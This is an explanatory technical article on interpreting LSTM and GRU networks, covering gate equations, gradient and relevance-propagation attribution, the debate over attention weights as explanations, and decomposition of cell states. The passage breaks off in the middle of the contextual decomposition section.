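# Interpreting LSTM and GRU Networks in Language and Speech: Attribution, Rule Extraction and State Decoding

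## What LSTM and GRU networks store, and four questions to ask of them

Long short-term memory (LSTM) networks and gated recurrent unit (GRU) networks are neural networks that process sequences, such as the words of a sentence, the characters of a file or the frames of a sound recording. They read one element at a time and carry a vector of numbers, the recurrent state, from each step to the next. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM in 1997, and the GRU followed in 2014. By 2017, Google was using LSTMs to transcribe speech, and Facebook was using them for about 4.5 billion translations a day.

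LSTM and GRU networks are hard to interpret because an engineer can print the state at any step, but will get perhaps several hundred numbers with no labels. Training rewards only good outputs, so the weights may encode the past in any way that produces them. Two networks with the same task and the same accuracy may therefore encode it differently.

### One update, repeated

In its plainest form a recurrent network applies a single function over and over:

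```
h = tanh(W x + U h_prev)
```

Here x is the current input vector, h_prev is the previous state, W and U are weight matrices, and tanh maps every number to between −1 and 1. The state starts as all zeros. The weights stay the same at every step, so one network can process text of any length. After the third word, h depends on the first two words only through h_prev.

A plain recurrent network computes its whole state afresh at each step. *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) identifies this overwriting as the key difference from the LSTM and the GRU, which keep the old content and add to it. Overwriting also makes training harder. To teach a network that an early word matters for a late output, the training algorithm has to pass an error signal, the gradient, back through every step in between, and the signal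 usually shrinks towards zero on the way. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed the LSTM to counter this shrinkage.

### The LSTM

An LSTM layer carries two vectors. The hidden state h is the layer's output, which also returns to the layer at the next step. The cell state c stays inside the layer, and only forgetting and adding change it. In the form that Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, use, with constant terms left out, the update runs:

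```
i = σ(W_i x + U_i h_prev)       input gate
f = σ(W_f x + U_f h_prev)       forget gate
o = σ(W_o x + U_o h_prev)       output gate
g = tanh(W_g x + U_g h_prev)    candidate
c = f · c_prev + i · g
h = o · tanh(c)
```

The function σ maps numbers to the range from 0 to 1, so each gate is a vector of fractions, one for each unit of the layer. The dots denote unit-by-unit multiplication. The forget gate, despite its name, sets how much of the old cell value stays, from none at 0 to all at 1. The candidate g is the proposed new content, and the input gate sets how much of it enters the cell. The output gate sets how much of the cell passes into h, and therefore how much the rest of the network receives at that step. In a stack of layers, each layer's h is the next layer's x.

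If a unit holds the value 1 and its forget gate stays at 0.9 for ten steps, 0.9^10 of that value remains, or about 35%. At 0.99 about 90% would remain, and at 0.5 about a thousandth. Small differences near 1 therefore have a large effect, because the value takes roughly a hundred steps to shrink as much at 0.99 as it does in ten steps at 0.9.

The 35% measures how much of the value remains, though, not how easily it can be read. If the network writes nothing else into that unit, 0.35 is as easy to read as 1, but if it adds ten new values of similar size, the old one may be impossible to recover from that unit alone.

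Written out over many steps, the cell state is a sum with one term for each past input. Each term is the value written at that input's step, multiplied by all the later forget gates. A word's term doesn't capture its full influence, because the gates depend on h_prev and therefore on earlier words. An early word also changes how much the network keeps and writes at later steps, and a method that scores words has to account for this indirect effect.

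A closed output gate can keep a value stored in c out of h for many steps, so a researcher who reads only h may miss it. Koppula, Sim and Chin (2018), in *Understanding Recurrent Neural State Using Memory Signatures*, describe their decoders as reading c.

Some parts of the LSTM matter more than others. In *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey* (2015), Greff and colleagues removed one component at a time. Removing the forget gate, or the tanh that squashes the cell state before output, significantly hurt performance on all three datasets. Removing the input gate or the output gate significantly hurt performance on speech and handwriting.

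### The GRU

Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced a simpler unit with two gates and no separate cell:

```
z = σ(W_z x + U_z h_prev)               update gate
r = σ(W_r x + U_r h_prev)               reset gate
h_new = tanh(W x + U (r · h_prev))      candidate
h = (1 − z) · h_prev + z · h_new
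```

The update gate slides each unit between its old value and the candidate. The reset gate sets how much of the old state goes into the candidate; near 0, the network computes the candidate as if the current input were the first. An update gate of 0.1 does the same work as an LSTM forget gate of 0.9, with the same 35% left after ten steps. (The equations here follow Chung and Karpathy. In Cho's original paper z plays the opposite part, and a gate near 1 keeps the old value.)

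An LSTM has separate gates for keeping an old value and writing a new one, so a unit can do both at full strength. A GRU uses a single gate for both, so the more of the new value it writes, the less of the old one it keeps. It also has no output gate, so it outputs its whole state, h, at every step, and h is the only state vector to interpret.

Whether an LSTM or a GRU performs better depends on the data. Chung and colleagues trained LSTM, GRU and plain tanh networks with about the same number of parameters to predict raw speech signals from two datasets. On the first, the average negative log-probability on test data (lower is better) was 2.70 for the LSTM, 3.59 for the GRU and 6.44 for the plain network. On the second, it was 1.26 for the LSTM, 0.88 for the GRU and 7.62 for the plain network.

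### Recurrent networks in 2026

Most large language models are now Transformers, which *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the industry standard. A Transformer keeps an entry for every past token (a word or piece of a word) in a cache, rather than compressing what it has read into one vector, so the cache grows with the text. It looks back through the entries using a mechanism called attention.

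LSTMs and GRUs are still used where small, constant computing requirements matter, and for forecasting from long series of measurements. *AIFL* (2026) presents a new LSTM for daily river-flow forecasts worldwide, and *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* (2026) uses a baseline LSTM adapted from Google's operational flood forecasting system. GRUs remain popular for cleaning up speech on small devices because they have few parameters, according to *Fast-ULCNet* (2026).

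Newer designs have brought the fixed-size state back into language modelling. *xLSTM* (Beck, Pöppel and colleagues, 2024) lists three limitations of the LSTM: it revises stored values poorly, squeezes information into one number per cell, and must process a text strictly in order because every gate depends on h_prev. One of the paper's two replacement units stores a matrix instead of a single number and drops the dependence on h_prev, so training can run in parallel. RWKV-7, presented in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), also stores the past in matrices, each 64 by 64 numbers however long the text.

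Mamba-2, another of these designs, computes its new state as a fraction α of the old state plus a contribution from the current input. This update forgets and adds as an LSTM does, except that the layer computes α from its current input and not from its previous state.

Builders of large models now mix such layers with attention. *M²RNN* (2026) uses one attention layer for every seven recurrent ones, which it describes as common production practice. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested what the recurrent part contributes in two hybrids, Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1. They let each model read a context, then kept either the attention cache or the recurrent state and discarded the other. With the cache alone, the models could still look up items from the context at 64–98% of their full accuracy, but with the recurrent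 state alone, accuracy fell to zero. For an instruction to answer in a certain language, the recurrent state alone preserved 70–80% of full accuracy, and the cache alone about 1%.

Discarding half of a model's memory creates a condition that did not occur in training, which could account for part of the collapse. So Afendulev and colleagues also paired the cache from one context with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer took its facts from the cache and its language from the recurrent state. These experiments show how each store affects the output, but not what the recurrent state contains. To find that out, the team proposes using trained probes, a tool from the LSTM literature.

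### The networks under study

Research on interpreting LSTMs and GRUs often focuses on a few kinds of network. The simplest is the sentence classifier. It might read a film review word by word, with each word represented as a vector. After the last word, a final layer turns the hidden state into a probability that the review is positive. The network produces one output for the whole text, so the question "why this output?" is well posed.

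At every step, a character-level language model outputs a probability for each character that might come next. Karpathy and colleagues trained such models on *War and Peace*, which contains about 3.3 million characters from a set of 87. Their largest one-layer LSTM had 512 cells, so it carried 1,024 numbers from step to step, 512 in c and 512 in h, however much text it had read.

An encoder-decoder speech recogniser has two recurrent networks, an encoder that reads the audio and a decoder that produces the transcript letter by letter. In the original design, which Cho and colleagues built for translation, the decoder received only the encoder's final hidden state as a summary of the whole input. Later systems, including the speech recogniser Listen, Attend and Spell, use attention to give the decoder access to the encoder's outputs at many time steps.

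### Cross-entropy and perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to a whole text by multiplying its predictions: the probability of the first character, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Training adjusts the weights to make the real text as probable as possible. The usual measure is cross-entropy, the average over all characters of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the character that actually came next. Perplexity is the same quantity turned back into a number of choices:

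```
cross-entropy = −(1/T) · Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})
perplexity    = exp(cross-entropy)
```

T is the number of characters, and log is the natural logarithm. A model that gives every correct character a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely characters. Guessing uniformly among the 87 distinct characters in *War and Peace* gives a perplexity of 87. The best network that Karpathy and colleagues trained on the novel, a three-layer GRU, reached a cross-entropy of 1.077, which is a perplexity of about 2.9.

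Perplexity depends on the text as much as on the model. Koppula and colleagues trained one LSTM on the *Wall Street Journal* and another on Shakespeare, then tested both on the newspaper. The first had a perplexity of 3.443 and the second 6.791. Their alphabet was smaller than Karpathy's, so the 3.443 is not comparable with his 2.9. Perplexity also measures only how well a network predicts, not what it stored from the text to make those predictions.

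### Four questions

If a classifier labels "The film was not good" as "negative", one can ask which inputs drove that output. Attribution methods score each word's contribution, and "not" should ideally score high. Contextual decomposition, a method for LSTMs, instead splits the output into the part due to a chosen phrase, such as "not good", and the part due to everything else. Either result applies only to one prediction on one text.

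Another question is what a unit responds to. To answer it, researchers run the network over a large body of text, record a single unit's value at every step and look for what coincides with its rises and falls. For example, a unit that tracks negation might switch on after "not" and off at the end of the clause. But a network may have no such unit, because it could spread negation over many units, each of which also does other things.

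Asking what the state contains avoids that difficulty by considering the whole vector at once. The researcher freezes the network, collects its states and trains a second model, a state decoder, to recover something from them. The target may be the input from a given number of steps back, as in the memory signatures of Koppula and colleagues, which chart how often the decoder is correct. It may also be a property such as whether the subject is plural, and the decoder is then usually called a probe. Success shows that the state contains the information, but not that the network uses it. For example, a decoder might well recover that the review began with "The", even though that word has almost no bearing on the verdict. To find out whether the network uses the information, the researcher has to change or remove part of the state and see whether the output changes.

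The most ambitious question is what procedure the network runs. Rule extraction tries to replace the network with an explicit model that behaves nearly the same, such as a list of predictive phrases or a finite automaton, which has a limited number of states and a fixed transition from each state for each input symbol. For the film review, two states might be enough to capture much of the network's behavior. The word "not" would move the automaton from one state to the other, and the current state would determine whether "good" counted for or against the film. Other researchers keep the continuous state and study it as a dynamical system, asking how each word moves the state, where it settles, and along which directions it retains information.

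## Scoring input words in sentiment classifiers

Of the ways to score the words behind a sentiment classifier's prediction, using the gradient takes the least computation. Training software already computes how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, and it can extend the same calculation one step further back, to the numbers that represent each word.

### Gradient saliency

Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, borrowed this idea from image recognition. They used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard collection of 11,855 sentences from film reviews. The treebank divides the sentences into 215,154 nested phrases, from single words to whole sentences, and labels each one on a scale from very negative to very positive.

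They trained three networks on it: a plain recurrent network, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM. The last of these runs one LSTM forwards and another backwards over the sentence and joins their results. Accuracy on whole sentences was:

| Network | Five classes | Positive or negative |
|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent | 42.9% | 85.0% |
| LSTM | 46.9% | 87.0% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 48.8% | 87.8% |

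Let e stand for the vectors of all the words in a sentence, and S_c(e) for the network's score for class c. S_c is a complicated curved function, but close to the actual input a straight line approximates it. This is the first-order Taylor expansion:

```
S_c(e) ≈ w · e + b        with  w = ∂S_c/∂e
saliency = |w|
```

Each entry of w measures how fast the score changes with one input number, and the absolute value of that entry is the number's saliency. Each word's vector has 60 numbers, so each word has 60 saliency values, which Li and colleagues drew as one row of a heatmap.

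For "I hate the movie", "hate" had high saliency in all three networks. The LSTM's heatmap was more focused than the plain network's, and in the bidirectional LSTM the other words had almost no saliency. Li and colleagues attributed this to the gates, which can filter out less relevant input. When they added "that I saw last night", words unrelated to sentiment had considerable saliency in the plain network, though "hate" still stood out.

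Then they tried "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". In the plain network's heatmap, nearly all the saliency fell on the second clause. Anyone looking at it would conclude that the network had lost track of "hate" by the end of the sentence, which is a known weakness of plain recurrent networks. Yet the network correctly classified the sentence as very negative. Li and colleagues also gave it "though the plot is interesting" alone, and it confidently labelled that clause positive. The negative verdict must therefore have come from the clause with hardly any saliency. (The LSTM's heatmap emphasised the first clause, and the bidirectional LSTM's emphasised both "hate the movie" and "plot is interesting".)

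Li and colleagues took this as a limitation of the method, because first derivatives only roughly approximate what a word contributes. This limitation also weakens their comparison of the three networks. If low saliency does not mean low influence, a sharply focused heatmap is poor evidence that the LSTM ignores the other words.

A decisive word can have a small gradient because of saturation. Suppose that a word raises a sum from 0 to 5, and that σ turns the sum into the probability that a review is negative. The word raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.993, but σ is almost flat at 5, where its slope is only 0.007.

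### Gradient times input, deletion and integrated gradients

A first improvement, *gradient times input*, comes from the Taylor expansion. The product w · e has one term for every input number, which is that number's contribution to the straight-line approximation. The method scores each word by adding up the terms for its vector, instead of using the bare slopes. The scores now have signs, so a word can count for or against a class. But they still depend on the slope at a single point. In the example above, the word would get 5 × 0.0066, or about 0.03.

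*Deletion*, or occlusion, measures a word's effect without using slopes. The researcher replaces the word's vector with zeros, runs the network again and records how far the score falls. In the example it falls by 0.493, as it should. The method needs one extra run per word, and it can miss words that duplicate each other. In "a dull, boring film", removing either "dull" or "boring" may change little because the other word is enough for the verdict, so both words could score near zero.

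*Integrated gradients*, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017, handles saturation by averaging the slope over a path. It starts from a reference input x0, often all zeros, and moves in a straight line to the real input x:

```
score_i = (x_i − x0_i) · average of ∂S/∂x_i along the line from x0 to x
```

The scores add up to S(x) − S(x0), so the word in the example again gets 0.493. The average takes dozens of gradient computations, though, and a different reference can give different scores.

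### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, divides the class score among the input words. The output unit starts with a relevance equal to its score, and fixed rules pass that relevance back one layer at a time until it reaches the words. The rules are meant to conserve relevance, so the total should stay the same from layer to layer.

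Most connections in a network are weighted sums. A unit j in the upper layer computes

```
z_j = Σ_i z_i · w_ij + b_j
```

where z_i are the values of the lower units, w_ij the weights and b_j a constant called the bias. Lower unit i has supplied the term z_i · w_ij, so it receives the same fraction of the relevance as it supplied of the sum:

```
R_i←j = (z_i · w_ij / z_j) · R_j
```

If the terms are 3 and −1, they sum to 2, and a relevance of 2 splits into 3 and −1. Each lower unit's relevance is then the sum of what it receives from all the units above it.

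This simple version has two problems. When terms nearly cancel, the fractions explode: with 3 and −2.99 the sum is 0.01, and the two units receive 300 and −299 times the relevance. The bias is also part of the sum but belongs to no input. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, therefore used a fuller rule:

```
R_i←j = [z_i·w_ij + (ε·sign(z_j) + δ·b_j)/N] / [z_j + ε·sign(z_j)] · R_j
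```

N is the number of lower units, and ε is a small constant, set to 0.001, that keeps the denominator away from zero. By default δ = 0 and the bias absorbs some relevance, while setting δ = 1 divides the bias equally among the lower units and keeps total relevance constant.

Relevance passes unchanged through activation functions such as tanh and σ because the rule uses each unit's value after the function. Relevance therefore does not shrink where the function's curve is flat.

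### Why products need their own rule

LSTMs and GRUs also multiply values together, and a product has no separate terms to divide between its factors. If a gate of 0.9 multiplies a signal of 2, the product is 1.8. Setting either one to zero would remove all of it, so each could be credited with the full 1.8. Gradient times input does credit each with the full amount, because the slope is 2 with respect to the gate (2 × 0.9 = 1.8) and 0.9 with respect to the signal (0.9 × 2 = 1.8). The scores add up to 3.6, twice the product, and every further multiplication on the way back to the words adds its own surplus.

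Arras and colleagues resolved this by giving everything to the signal:

```
R_gate = 0
R_signal = R_product
```

They argued that the gate already has its effect when the network reads the text. A nearly closed gate makes the product small, so the product contributes little to the sums above it and receives little relevance in return. The gate's value therefore affects the relevance scores even though the gate itself receives no relevance.

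The cell state update c = f · c_prev + i · g is a sum of two products. Relevance arriving at c is split in proportion to these products. The old cell value c_prev then receives all of the first product's share, and the candidate g receives all of the second's. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) repeated this step back through time in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, assuming for simplicity that each candidate depends only on the current word. Under this assumption, each word receives relevance in proportion to its term in the cell state's sum over past inputs, so relevance fades over time exactly as the stored value does.

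The 2019 chapter also offers a mathematical justification. It expands the relevance of a product around the nearest point where that relevance is zero. The signal is zero there and the gate is unchanged, so the gate's first-order term is zero.

### Results on film reviews

In 2017 Arras and colleagues tested their relevance propagation rule on a bidirectional LSTM that Li's team had trained and released. The model classified 46.3% of the treebank's test sentences correctly into five classes, and 82.9% into two. They compared the rule with squared gradients summed over each word's vector, a method closely related to Li's saliency.

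Squared gradients cannot be negative, so they cannot separate words that support a class from words that oppose it. When the target class was "very negative", they gave fairly high scores to "thrilling" in one sentence and "must-see" in another. Relevance propagation usually gave such words a negative score. It also scored negation according to what followed. With the same target class, "n't" got a negative score in "do n't waste your money", where it softens a harsh word, while negations before "worth", "funny" or "good" got positive scores.

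The team then ranked all the words in the 2,210 test sentences by their scores for "very positive". The top ten by squared gradient included "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully". The top ten by relevance included "funnier", "charm", "gorgeous" and "excellent", although "wall" appeared on both lists.

A score can look sensible to people and still misrepresent the network, so Arras and colleagues also ran a deletion test. They took the 1,849 test sentences of ten words or more and removed up to five words from each. In correctly classified sentences, they removed the words with the highest scores for the true class first, and accuracy fell fastest with relevance propagation. In misclassified sentences, they removed the lowest-scoring words first to see whether this would correct the classification. Relevance propagation again did best, and squared gradients did worse than removing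 words at random. The result for misclassified sentences follows largely from how the scores work, since the lowest squared gradients mark words with no effect, such as "of" and "a", and removing those words doesn't correct the classification.

In 2019 Arras and colleagues repeated the test with more methods, including three other rules for dividing relevance between a gate and the signal it multiplies. One rule splits relevance equally, and the other two divide it according to the values of the gate and signal. All three did about as badly as deleting words at random. When the most relevant words were deleted first, the rule that gives all relevance to the signal did about as well as occlusion and contextual decomposition. Gradient times input came next, then the plain gradient. Occlusion has an advantage in this test because it also scores words by deleting them. The signal rule doesn't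 have this advantage, and it needs only one forward and one backward pass. It also passed a test on simple arithmetic, where the task determines the correct scores.

### Words that act through gates

Giving the gate nothing has a cost, because it leaves out the indirect influence that a word has through the gates at later steps.

In an experiment outside language, Arras and colleagues trained a simplified LSTM, without forget or output gates, to predict the final reward from records of a small game. A player moves along a line and collects coins, but coins count only after the player has picked up a moneybag. The signal rule assigned relevance to the coins and none to the moneybag, although no reward is possible without it. The network had learned to store the moneybag and use it to open the input gate, which then let the network count coins. When the researchers let some relevance flow through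 the gates, the moneybag received relevance too.

The equal split was one of the rules that did no better than chance on film reviews, but it was also among those that identified the moneybag. The right rule for products therefore depends on what a particular network uses its gates for, which is usually unknown in advance. The same problem could have affected the scores for negation in the sentiment classifier. Negation did receive scores there, but the signal rule assigns scores only through the signals, so they omit any additional effect that "not" had on the gates.

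### Relevance in newer recurrent models

The same choice also arises in newer recurrent networks. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) adapts relevance propagation to Mamba, the predecessor of Mamba-2. It treats the input-dependent factors that scale Mamba's old state and new input as constants, so they receive no relevance, as in the 2017 rule. Mamba then multiplies the output of this recurrence by a further gate, and MambaLRP splits relevance equally between the two. Unlike an LSTM gate, this gate can exceed 1, so it may carry content of its own, which could be why an equal split suits it better.

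Rezaei Jafari and colleagues evaluated the method by deleting words in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, and measuring the gap between the two curves, where a larger gap is better. On film reviews with a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba, MambaLRP scored 1.248, the better of two attention-based methods 0.626, integrated gradients 0.216 and gradient times input −0.106. The treatment of the state update mattered most. In a separate film-review test, removing it lowered the score from 1.978 to 0.577, while removing the equal split at the gate lowered it to 1.721.

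Two methods from late 2026 do give the gates a share. They explain the difference between two runs of a network, one on the real input and one on a reference. If a gate changes by Δg between the runs and a signal by Δs, the product changes by

```
Δ(g·s) = s0·Δg + g0·Δs + Δg·Δs
```

where g0 and s0 are the reference values. The first term goes to the gate and the second to the signal. The last arises only because both changed, so each gets half. Suppose the signal rises from 0 to 2 and the gate from 0.5 to 0.9. The product rises from 0 to 1.8, of which the gate receives 0.4 and the signal 1.4. The 2017 rule would give them 0 and 1.8.

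*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to language models, including Qwen3.5-9B, which combines attention with a gated recurrent memory. The method keeps the model's answer fixed, masks the context words being explained and measures how much less probable the answer becomes. Backward rules then divide the drop among the masked words. For the recurrent memory, the method averages two calculations in which the masked and unmasked runs swap roles, and it assigns part of the score to each of the memory's retention and write gates. On 48 questions that require combining several facts, the top-ranked sentences included every supporting fact in 95.8% of cases, compared with 58.3% for FlashTrace, an earlier method. DeltaTrace also did better than FlashTrace on 9 of 13 tasks in a deletion test.

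Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, did something similar for VMamba, a version of Mamba that classifies images. On 1,000 test images, their method beat MambaLRP when they replaced deleted pixels with an average colour, but the two were roughly level when they used a blurred copy of the image instead. The size of the advantage therefore depends on what replaces the deleted pixels.

Kakati and Puhan also planted four errors in their own code to see whether their checks would catch them. One, a wrong derivative, left the sum of the scores exactly right, so the conservation check missed it and only a different check caught it. They also found that the shares of the output assigned to parts of the network do not predict the effect of intervening on those parts. Scores that add up to the output divide it consistently, but many other divisions would also add up to it.

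*Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* (2026) extends relevance propagation to LSTM cells inside larger networks that process changing graphs.

### The dispute over attention weights

Many LSTM classifiers use attention: they compute a weight for the hidden state at every word and base the prediction on the weighted average, rather than on the final hidden state alone. Because the weights are positive and add up to 1, they look like ready-made word scores, and researchers often presented them that way. They therefore seem to make the calculations above unnecessary.

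Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain the predictions of bidirectional LSTMs on tasks such as question answering and classifying sentiment, news topics and medical records. They argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should roughly agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

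They first compared how attention, gradients and deletion rank the words of each text, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Between attention and gradients, τ averaged about 0.39 on the treebank, 0.37 on longer film reviews from IMDb, and only about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. Agreement between attention and deletion was mostly similar or weaker. When they replaced the LSTM with a simple layer that processes each word separately, τ between attention and gradients rose to 0.69 on the treebank.

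They then changed the attention weights of trained networks. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the output. For each text, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. They often found weights close to the maximum possible distance from the originals. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste", from "what a waste of time", while the alternative weights highlighted "was". The network's output was 0.01 in both cases.

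Jain and Wallace suspected that the hidden states were responsible. Each attention weight applies to a hidden state rather than a word, and in a bidirectional LSTM each hidden state may contain information from the entire text. In that review, every "was" comes before "waste", so the backward-reading LSTM reads "waste" before it reaches "was". A high weight on "was" could therefore reflect the effect of "waste". This would also explain why attention agreed much better with gradients when each word was represented separately.

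Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the ranking results but objected to the alternative weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace set the alternative weights directly, without using those parameters. They also searched for alternative weights separately for each text. An average IMDb review has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights to preserve one number, and its success is unsurprising. Moreover, finding a second explanation does not make the first one false.

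They ran their own tests on six of the datasets. They first checked whether the networks needed attention by fixing all the attention weights to be equal. Performance barely changed on the two news datasets, so they dropped these, because changing the weights proves little if a network does not need its attention. They also retrained the same network from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. It varied little on the treebank but a lot for patients without diabetes in the medical records, so very different weights are less remarkable for those patients.

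Next they trained a complete network to imitate the original's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. Unlike the earlier search, this network had to compute its weights for all texts with one set of parameters. On IMDb, one such network matched the original's performance with an average distance of 0.405 between the weights, where the maximum is about 0.69. On the treebank, another reached 0.514. The distances were smaller than Jain and Wallace's search had suggested, but a network could still learn alternative weights.

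In the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the weights are useful outside the network that produced them. They trained a simple network that processes each word in isolation, and combined its results using weights from different sources. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Network and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Treebank | IMDb |
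|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Single words, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Single words, own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Single words, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Single words, weights from the imitator | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

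The simple network performed better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, while the imitator's weights seriously hurt its performance on three of the four datasets. The exception was anaemia, where the imitator's weights had stayed closer to the LSTM's. An LSTM's attention weights therefore do reflect which words tend to matter for a task. But the test measures how useful the weights are to a different network, not whether the LSTM relied on the highlighted words for a given prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention's value as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that their imitators are a reason for caution when looking for a single faithful explanation.

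*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asked why anyone who wants faithful word scores should use attention when other methods exist for that purpose. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) considered only tasks where attention agrees with other measures of importance. They tested whether showing people the attention weights increased their trust in a model and their reliance on it, and concluded that attention fails as an explanation even on these tasks. A 2023 survey, *Explainability for Large Language Models*, judged that the debate was unlikely to end soon.

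More recent work computes word scores from attention weights. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) presents AT2, a method for language models. AT2 measures how removing parts of the input affects a model's output, and learns to predict those effects by combining the weights from the model's attention components. Its scores are about as good as those of methods that need far more computation.

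## Splitting a prediction among words and phrases

An LSTM's cell state is a sum with one term for each word, and a classifier's scores are weighted sums of its last hidden state. Researchers can therefore use the network's own equations to split a prediction among the words, without computing gradients or deleting anything. Murdoch and Szlam (2017) proposed two ways to do this in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*.

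### Two ways to split the cell state

Both start from the class score, Σ w · o_T · tanh(c_T). Here w holds the weights for the class, T is the position of the last word, and Σ adds over the units of the layer. The simpler version follows the cell while the network reads. Word t moves the cell from c_{t−1} to c_t, and its score is the effect of that move:

```
cell-difference score = Σ w · o_T · (tanh(c_t) − tanh(c_{t−1}))
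```

When one adds up these scores for the whole text, every intermediate value cancels and only tanh(c_T) remains, so the total is the class score. (Murdoch and Szlam take the exponential of each score, which turns the sum into a product and gives an irrelevant word a score of 1.)

The trouble is that this score records what a word did to the cell at the time, even if the network forgot it afterwards. The additive form corrects for that by multiplying each word's write, i · g, by all the later forget gates:

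```
e_t = i_t · g_t · f_{t+1} · f_{t+2} · … · f_T
c_T = e_1 + e_2 + … + e_T
```

A tanh still stands between c_T and the output, so the terms are not yet scores. The method adds them one word at a time, in reading order, and records how much the tanh changes:

```
additive score = Σ w · o_T · (tanh(e_1 + … + e_t) − tanh(e_1 + … + e_{t−1}))
```

As an example, a single cell reads a text of three words, with w and o_T both equal to 1. The words add 0.8, −0.1 and −1.2 to the cell, and the forget gate is 0.9 at word two and 0.5 at word three. The cell's value is 0.8 after the first word, 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.62 after the second, and 0.5 × 0.62 − 1.2 = −0.89 after the third. The −1.2 is slightly out of range, since i · g always lies between −1 and 1, but the arithmetic is the same.

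| Word | Write | Left in the final cell | Cell-difference score | Additive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Two | −0.1 | −0.05 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Three | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.26 | −1.01 |
| Total | | −0.89 | −0.71 | −0.71 |

Both columns of scores have the same total, apart from rounding, but the cell-difference score gives word one nearly twice as much as the other score does. Less than half of word one's contribution remains at the end, and the cell-difference score counts this loss in the scores of words two and three. That makes them look like evidence against word one, although the network only let word one's contribution fade.

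The difference is easy to see on real text. Murdoch and Szlam trained an LSTM to answer questions about films from Wikipedia articles, and asked it who starred in *West Is West*. With the additive score, "it stars" and the name of the actor Aqib Khan stood out, and most other words scored about 1. The cell-difference scores fluctuated along the whole sentence, and the gradient scores were in between. Murdoch and Szlam also used their scores to find predictive phrases for a rule-based classifier.

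The additive form still depends on an arbitrary choice, the order in which the terms are added. *Input Switched Affine Networks* (Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) describes the decomposition as exact but not unique. In the example, adding the terms from the last word back to the first gives word one tanh(−0.89) − tanh(−1.25) = 0.14 instead of 0.35, while the total stays the same. Nothing in the network makes reading order the right one, because the tanh acts on the finished sum.

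Both methods also score only individual words. To score "not good", one has to combine the scores for "not" and "good", and the combination has no separate term for their interaction.

### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, introduced contextual decomposition to score a phrase as a whole. The researcher chooses a phrase, and the method runs the network over the text as usual while keeping two accounts of the state, one for the phrase and one for everything else:

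```
h = β_h + γ_h
c = β_c + γ_c
```

β is the part due to the phrase alone, and γ is the part in which other words had a hand. All four vectors start at zero. At the end, the phrase's score for a class is Σ w · β_h, and the rest of the text accounts for Σ w · γ_h.

The difficulty lies in updating the accounts at each word, because the gates mix everything together. The forget gate, for example, is

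```
f = σ(W_f x + U_f β_h + U_f γ_h + b_f)
```

with β_h and γ_h from the previous step. The last term, b_f, is the bias, one of the constants that the equations in the first section left out. The current word's term, W_f x, goes with the phrase if the word is in the phrase, and otherwise with the rest. But σ applies to the sum, so one cannot simply apply it to each part and add the results.

The first step is therefore to *linearise* the gate, which means writing it as a sum of contributions. Murdoch and colleagues add the inputs one at a time and record how much each changes the output. Since the order matters, as it did in the three-word example, they average over all possible orders. For a tanh with two inputs:

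```
L(y1) = ½ · [tanh(y1) − tanh(0)] + ½ · [tanh(y1 + y2) − tanh(y2)]
```

If y1 = 2 and y2 = 1, then tanh(3) = 0.995 splits into 0.599 for y1 and 0.396 for y2. The Shapley value in game theory uses the same averaging to divide a payoff among players according to what each adds on joining the group. Murdoch and colleagues made one exception, always putting the bias first because this improved their results.

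The second step multiplies out the cell update. Each gate is now a sum of three parts, so the products break up into cross-terms:

```
f · c_prev = (f_phrase + f_rest + f_bias) · (β_c + γ_c)
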